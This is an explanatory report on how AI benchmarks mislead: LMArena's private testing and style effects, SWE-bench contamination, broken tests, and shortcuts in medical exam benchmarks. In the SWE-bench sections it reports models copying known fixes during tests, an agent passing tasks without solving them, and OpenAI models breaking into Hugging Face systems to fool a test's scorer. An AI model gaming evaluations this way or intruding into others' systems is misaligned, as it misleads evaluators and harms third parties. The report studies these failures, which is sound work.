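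They also object to the way LMArena retired models. It had officially listed 47 as retired, but by their count it had almost stopped using another 205 in battles without announcing it. Retiring models can distort the ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time, and a retired model keeps the rating it earned on the older mix. Non-English prompts, for example, rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

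### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings, though the two sides are closer on some of them than the tone suggests.

LMArena denies that it had an unstated policy, citing the rules on unreleased models it published in March 2024. It also promises to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which implies that this was not explicit in the earlier rules.

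LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, counting those that handle images, which was more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already reported that Cohere's four private entries on the main leaderboard were experiments for their study, and that the company had never submitted one before. Even if every developer may test privately, few know they can, and those who do have an advantage.

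LMArena says 40.9% of the data went to open models and accuses Singh and colleagues of counting only 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the study lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that only have public weights (29.7%). Together, the two categories make up 38.6%.

LMArena says it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

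The Cohere team had also entered two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, so the scores do not show a difference in quality. Two identical models with margins of about 21 points would differ by 12 on average. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that a developer who may choose between the two scores will publish the higher one.

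LMArena objects that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts judged by an AI instead of human voters, so the 112% is not evidence about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But such a correlation may weaken once somebody trains for one of the tests, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of drilled school tests. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps on the Arena, though the size of the benefit with human voters is unknown.

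The sharpest disagreement was over private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests many variants and publishes the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. LMArena responds that these numbers follow from a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

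### What the best of 27 gains from luck

To check these figures, suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest rating. Each measured rating is the same true rating plus a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true rating with 27 variants, and 2.25 with 50.

With 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error is about 6.3 points. The best of 27 variants should score about 13 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14. LMArena's figure of 11 points is in the same range. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would score 22 points too high.

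For the best of 20 variants to rate 50 points above the average, as in the simulation, the measured ratings must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times what chance produces at 3,000 votes. Real variants may well differ that much. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that did well on different benchmarks. They were rated 1097 and 1059, a 38-point gap that is mostly not due to chance.

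Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is again 6.3 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the best should be about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena voters, and the other 4 are luck. This supports LMArena's argument that large gains have to come from real differences between models, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

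A lucky gain of 13 points is still enough to change a model's ranking, even though it would raise the model's chance of beating an equally good one only from 50% to 52%, a difference a user would never notice. In the September 2026 table, 13 more points would have moved Kimi K3 Max, the leading Chinese model, from 12th place to eighth or better.

New votes remove this error faster if the site discards the old ones. If the original 3,000 votes stay in the calculation, 3,000 new ones cut the expected excess from 13 points to about 6, and 27,000 new ones cut it to about 1. If the site discards the votes from before the release, the excess disappears at once, but the rating is less precise for a while.

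### Luck, style and substitution

Critics of Llama 4 often conflated three practices. One is picking whichever variant scored highest by luck, which Meta had the opportunity to do with its 27 variants. Another is tuning a model's style to the voters, which Meta's own description of the experimental Maverick suggests it did. The third is reporting the score of a model other than the one released, which was LMArena's complaint. A developer can do any of these without the others, and each needs its own remedy.

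More votes make a model's rating less subject to chance, but they don't remove the effect of style. If voters like long, cheerful answers, additional voters will probably like them too, and a model tuned to give such answers will keep its rating. LMArena, however, wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

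The Arena rating accurately measures which answers visitors prefer, even for a model tuned to please them. Many readers of the leaderboard treat it as a measure of how capable a model is, which raises a problem of construct validity because voters cannot always tell whether a well-presented answer is correct. AI graders similarly tend to favor longer answers.

LMArena had already developed a partial correction, called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. They add the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, almost as if it were another contestant:

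P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*ξ*_B − *ξ*_A − *γz*))

Here *z* is the difference in length between the answers divided by their combined length, and *γ* is the weight that best fits the votes. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives *z* = 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. Other terms cover headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With these terms included, a model no longer gets credit for wins that the length and formatting of its answers can explain. GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

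Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has limits. Longer answers may also be better, for instance when a model sets out its reasoning step by step, and votes alone cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. The method also adjusts only for features that somebody has thought to count, so it would not correct for a flattering tone.

Style control moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported. Length and formatting therefore account for only a small part of the gap to 32nd place. The rest may have come from appealing features that style control does not adjust for or from better answers, but the ranks are not enough to tell which.

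The high rating belonged to an experimental version of Maverick that people choosing a model could not download. How much of its score was test-specific gain, in the score equation's terms, hardly matters to them, because the score did not measure the public Maverick. No statistical correction can fix that, so Chatbot Arena has to test the model that people will use.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, requires developers who want a score listed before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. The model must become generally available within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

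Arena uses a label to warn that a model's score may be partly due to luck. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 a model that was tested anonymously is tagged "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes after its release. LMArena had first promised the label only for developers who tested more than ten variants in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers all developers but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still had the tag when it entered the ranking in eighth place in September 2026.

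Next to each model's rank, Arena now shows the best and worst rank the model could have, given all the models' margins of error. Style control seems to be the default for text, since the changelog lists the formula without it as an exception for the search leaderboard. Arena has also strengthened its filters. One limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and another discards votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

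Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena still allows several variants with no fixed limit, and a developer can withdraw one before its rating has settled. It now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had urged. It shows public models at roughly equal rates, with some adjustments.

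LMArena is less open with its data than it once promised to be. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it said that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce the ratings. The current policy mentions releasing "a fraction" of the data. Developers who test unreleased models still receive conversations from those tests to help improve the models.

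Those developers are now also potential customers, because Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI companies in September 2025. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026. That month Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models using sessions in which they carry out tasks for users, rather than by which answers people prefer. It tracks how often a model takes unrequested actions, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished the job.

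## SWE-bench Verified and leaked coding solutions

A computer can grade programming tests by running the code and checking whether it works, so the scores don't depend on voters' tastes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models this way on 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The correct answers to the tasks are also on GitHub. When AI companies released new models, they came to quote results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset.

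### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

Each task begins with an issue, a note reporting a bug or requesting a feature. A programmer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers reviewed and accepted. The pull request contains the new code, known as the gold patch, and tests that check it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how these records become a graded task. The model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the human fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the grading software runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so passing these tests should mean the model has resolved the issue. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit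 only if it passes every test in both groups.

Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix can fail them even if it works. In a task from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that a function ignores one of its settings. A fix passes the test only if it gives a warning with the exact wording that the programmers settled on in a discussion the model cannot see.

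In 2024 OpenAI set out to remove such tasks. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers rating each one from 0 to 3 for vague descriptions and for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped a task if any developer gave it a 2 or a 3, or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving roughly 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these, keeping as many as it could of those that would take a programmer over an hour and picking the rest at random.

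GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

### The tests that were still unfair

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examining 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they flagged.

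The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix does not need. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description does not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are also flawed. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the record at the time. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

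One task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three separate bugs in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The narrow tests matter more for contamination, because they can reward a model for remembering the answer. One task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to use type hints, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If a model puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams. A model that had seen the original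 fix in training could use the right name and pass, while a better programmer who had not seen it would probably fail.

A similar task from the web framework Django requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, that is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (Django versions). This was one of 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. The gain from memory could be smaller than that, since the model may have guessed some details from the surrounding code, or larger, since memory can also help with fair tasks.

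### What three models could recite

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per task to draw out details by varying its questions. Another model judged how much each reply added to what GPT-5 had supplied, and the strongest cases were checked again for answers that GPT-5 had given away.

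GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django task and part of a sentence from its description. It named the right file and method and produced the exact condition that the fix added. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task, about the rules for valid usernames. It reproduced details of the description word for word, along with the corrected rule. Claude Opus 4.5, when asked about the astronomy library Astropy, named the file and method and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them.

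The Astropy example is weaker evidence than the other two. The fix only deleted those lines, so Claude could have learned them from an ordinary public copy of Astropy from before the fix. The question also described what the fix was meant to stop. GPT-5.2, by contrast, recited a line that the fix had added.

The probe shows that the models' training data included material on at least some of the tasks, but not that any company put it there to raise its score. The material could have been included unintentionally, since Django's code and release notes, for example, are public and widely copied.

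The probe also doesn't show how much the exposure raised scores. OpenAI published selected examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce from memory, and a model may have memorized a fix that it could have written anyway. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure.

### Putting a number on familiarity

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect. They first tested recall by showing models each issue description a piece at a time, without giving them access to the code. Human experts judged whether the replies contained details the models had not yet been shown. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, though sometimes only of an affected file's name, and produced specific details of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

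They then disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote the code near the bug and reworded the issue. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated between the real and the invented names, so the model could work entirely in the disguised version.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Fall in points |
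|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures come from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so a larger fall was to be expected. For the other three models, the new names caused most of the fall, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. The models also had to search more. On one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

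Disguising a project might make it harder to work with, whether or not the model knew the original. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

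Some of this familiarity is useful. A programmer who knows Django well will fix a new Django bug faster, and that counts as ability in the score equation. The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore reflect both knowledge of popular projects and memory of particular fixes, neither of which would help a company whose code no model has seen.

### SWE-bench Pro and the fall in scores

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three parts. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Another 858 tasks, from 12 different projects, stay private so that Scale can later check for overfitting to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes only the scores on these.

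The open-source projects in SWE-bench Pro all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. When OpenAI ran its contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete patch. The licences seem to have helped somewhat, though the reason may just be that the projects are less famous than Django.

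The tasks are also longer. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks require changing only one or two lines. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, people added a list of requirements to each task, along with any names that the tests expect. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The tests accept such a narrow range of solutions that a model usually fails without the extra information.

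Deng and colleagues reported that the best models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on the new benchmark. Much of that drop came from limiting models to 50 turns and $2 per task. In the main results, which had no spending limit, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.6%. The new tasks are also harder by design, so the rest of the drop cannot be attributed to leaked answers.

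Scores on the start-ups' code are lower still, with GPT-5 solving 15.7% of those tasks. The gap remains in late 2026. Morph, a software vendor that summarises Scale's leaderboard, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, and notes that the models rank differently on the two sets. Leaked answers could explain part of these differences, but commercial code may also be harder to work on.

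### Broken graders and copied fixes

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to adopt it. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help, and the most common fault was that the tests barely checked the required behaviour. One task required a wrong answer because its tests were copied from the project before the maintainers noticed that "is not one of" had been confused with "is one of".

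OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

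Some of the rise in scores came from models that looked up the answer during the test. In contamination, by contrast, the model sees the answer in training. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes tests at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor cut off access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

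Such unequal gains can reverse a ranking, as they did for the imaginary models A and B. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 79.2% to 76.3% under the usual conditions. When the models could not access the fixes, Composer 2.5 trailed 71.6% to 76.1%.

A model that copies a fix might have been able to write one itself. Scale AI found that a leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it still solved 237 of them (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The other 114 tasks account for almost 16 points of the model's score. Cutting off the internet may also deprive a model of legitimate help, such as documentation, so copying may not explain the whole difference. Finding an existing fix is often sensible in ordinary work, and it inflates a score only when readers take the score as a measure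 of how well the model can solve the problem itself.

Training can teach a model to look up answers online even if no developer intends it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that developers also use tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning, where a model that finds the answer online and passes the tests earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. Flawed tests can also teach a model to write bad code by rewarding it when that code passes.

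Models can also cheat without copying leaked solutions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found that an agent could pass almost every SWE-bench task without solving any of them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scorer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

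### The repaired benchmark

Scale AI released a repaired version of the public tasks, SWE-bench Pro V2, in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together about two thirds of the original set. They corrected instructions but did not rewrite tests to match them. After each correction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new instructions, and the team kept the correction only if that fix passed. Models can no longer reach the internet during the test, and the team grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

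Many of the models' apparent failures turned out to be faults in the tasks. Of the 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had never been solved by any system, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. On the full set of 642 tasks, scores range from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, which failed four tasks. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences between the strongest systems do not reflect ability.

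They also offer a harder subset of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They chose these tasks partly because several families of models had failed them, so low scores there are to some extent a result of the selection.

Even after the repairs, models may have memorised answers, because the tasks' fixes were public before the models were trained. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking internet access does not prevent this. The tests may also still be too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks could be passed without a proper fix, although AI models made those judgements. A system that scores 99.4% therefore passes nearly all the tests but may not have solved nearly all the problems.

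### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can pass fair tests even if no project would want it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

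Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem.

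The automated scores also rose faster than the maintainers' scores, by about 10 points a year. METR treats this as weak evidence, because the difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only the models that were the best of their time.

The maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, and would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 issues. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests are unfair, because OpenAI had looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a patch can fix a bug without meeting a maintainer's standards.

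The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that they are incapable of writing acceptable code. Newer models may also do better. The gap reflects a problem of construct validity, which fresh tasks alone would not improve.

### Coding scores in late 2026

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Pro, it named no replacement and called for new tests written from scratch by experienced developers. DeepSWE is one attempt to build such a test. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes it as 113 original tasks across 91 projects, with newly written solutions that the projects never merged into their public code.

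In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had been copying fixes. The Decoder reports that the change raised GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, from 65 points to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, at 73. Cursor had found that GPT models generally gained less from copied fixes than the newest Claude models did, which may explain part of the shift.

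Companies still quote SWE-bench Pro results for new models, but the figures are hard to compare. Morph notes that Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and several other recent models have no entry on Scale's standardised public leaderboard, so any figures for them come from their developers. Outsiders can sometimes check such claims. The Center for AI Safety says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4.

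Even an accurate score depends on how the test was run. Companies have not always used the same tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 Verified tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The software that lets a model read files and run commands can also affect the score. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that the open-weight model Inkling scored from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on which of three such programs it used, while GLM-5.3 varied by less than a percentage point.

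## Medical licensing questions as a test of AI

AI researchers borrowed standardised tests that medicine already used for people. The best known is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took the questions from real and mock exams that anyone could read online. Researchers usually use the name "MedQA" for the English part, which has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

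One example question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. It gives his sexual history, including unprotected sex on a recent trip, and his temperature, pulse and blood pressure. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The model must choose the most likely cause from chlamydia (the right answer), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

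Similar sets include MedMCQA, which has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). PubMedQA pairs research abstracts with questions to be answered yes, no or maybe. MedBullets, a newer and much smaller set, consists of clinical cases for people revising for the American exams.

### From a failing mark to the ceiling

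The best system that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. People need about 60% to pass, and experts score about 87%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists later scores: 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex in 2022, then 86.1% for GPT-4 and 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 in 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview later reached 96%.

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models themselves, most of them open-weight. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top MedQA score of 94.7%, and the next two models scored too close to them to be distinguished. On 52% of the questions, all twelve models in the main comparison answered correctly, including one with only 4 billion parameters. Scores on the other test sets have changed less. The best score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, below the experts' 90%, and the best on PubMedQA was 81.6%, almost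 the same as GPT-4's in 2023.

Scores have also risen on exams from other countries. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national exam. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 7,485 official questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on the exam that German students take after their second year and 98.4% on the one they take after their fifth.

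Companies use scores like these to advertise their products. In 2025 OpenEvidence, whose clinical AI tool combines a language model with retrieval of medical literature, announced that its system scored 100% on the US licensing exam. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, observe that vendors generally emphasize benchmark accuracy when they market such systems for use with patients.

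A perfect score adds little to what a buyer already knew, since general models were scoring in the mid-90s on questions of this kind. The last few points can also depend on faulty answer keys, because a perfect score on a test with some wrong keys requires matching the mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across their four benchmarks that all twelve models missed, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 107 keys, and it faulted 65. Only 12 of the 107 questions came from MedQA, and no clinician checked the audit.

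### Replacing the right answer

A model can score highly by working through the case or by recognising a familiar answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by replacing the correct option in 100 sampled MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each question, 68 questions remained. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

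| Model | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The middle three models share a row because the paper's text and its table disagree about which of them lost how much.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. The scores of the two models built for reasoning fell least. But the test does not show whether a model failed because it had memorised the original answer, because it relies on picking the most plausible option, or because it tends not to reject all the listed options.

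These models are now old. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) ran related tests on GPT-5.5 and three other models with 100 MedQA questions. Shuffling the options had no detectable effect on three of the models, and GPT-5.5 went from 94 correct answers to 98, a difference that could be chance. When the right answer was missing, so that the proper response was to decline, GPT-5.5 still gave a confident answer to 12 of the 100 questions. The weakness had therefore not gone away, but the 12% does not measure progress since Bedi and colleagues' experiment, because declining is a different task from choosing "none of the other answers".

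### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all the answer options, so the models had to answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer matched the official one. Average accuracy across MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The table gives some of the results for MedQA alone.

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
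| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 18.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 35.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 65.6% | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 32.4 |

MedGemma, which Google specialised for medicine, led Mistral Large 3 by 3 points when the answer options were shown and trailed it by more than 9 when they were not. Across the three benchmarks, the two MedGemma models' scores fell more than any other model's when the options were removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options.

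Another reason for the fall is that some exam questions make little sense without their list of options. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, a man has the signs of ALS, a disease of the motor nerves, and the question is which of the following "is most likely associated with the cause". The right option is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. Without the list, a model could name some other real cause of ALS and lose the point, because the grader could only compare each answer with the official one. The grader itself seems sound, since a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts on these answers agreed with 49.

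The models also wrote much less without the answer options. According to the study's cost records, MedGemma 27B used roughly 1,600 tokens per question with the options and 180 without them, counting the question itself, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 1,600 to 490. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute the fall in scores to the missing options, but part of it probably comes from models answering with little reasoning. This may explain more of MedGemma's large losses than its medical training does.

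### Questions without their pictures

Some medical benchmarks include X-rays, skin photographs or microscope slides. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Microsoft tested whether models need these pictures, using 743 questions from a benchmark named after the journal NEJM and 1,141 from one named after JAMA. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone.

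| Model | NEJM, with and without images | JAMA, with and without images | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The small drops in score on JAMA are mostly due to the benchmark itself. Clinicians who reviewed it judged that most of its questions could be answered from the text alone. This is a problem of construct validity, because it makes a high score weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

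On the 175 questions that require an image, three of these models scored over 37% without it, while random guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor should do when the scan is missing, but the exam's scoring rule gives no credit for refusing. Gu and colleagues' prompts told the models to reply only with an option, so the models that guessed were following instructions.

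To find out where the extra points came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four had been replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level expected from guessing. The original options must therefore have contained some clue. They may have resembled the right answer in ways that gave it away, or the model may have seen the question in training and recognised it by its options, since a text as generic as "What is the diagnosis?" could not identify it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

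Some of the other results are less striking than the paper suggests. GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions without images correctly when the options were reordered, which could be chance. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised its score by five points, and Gu and colleagues infer that the model treats "Unknown" as a weak distractor rather than a way to abstain. They are probably right, because a model that never picks "Unknown" is guessing among four options instead of five, which raises its expected score from guessing from 20% to 25%.

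In a final test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that fitted a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to learned associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. GPT-5 still chose the option that matched the new image about half the time, so it was using the images to some extent.

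### Would people lose points too?

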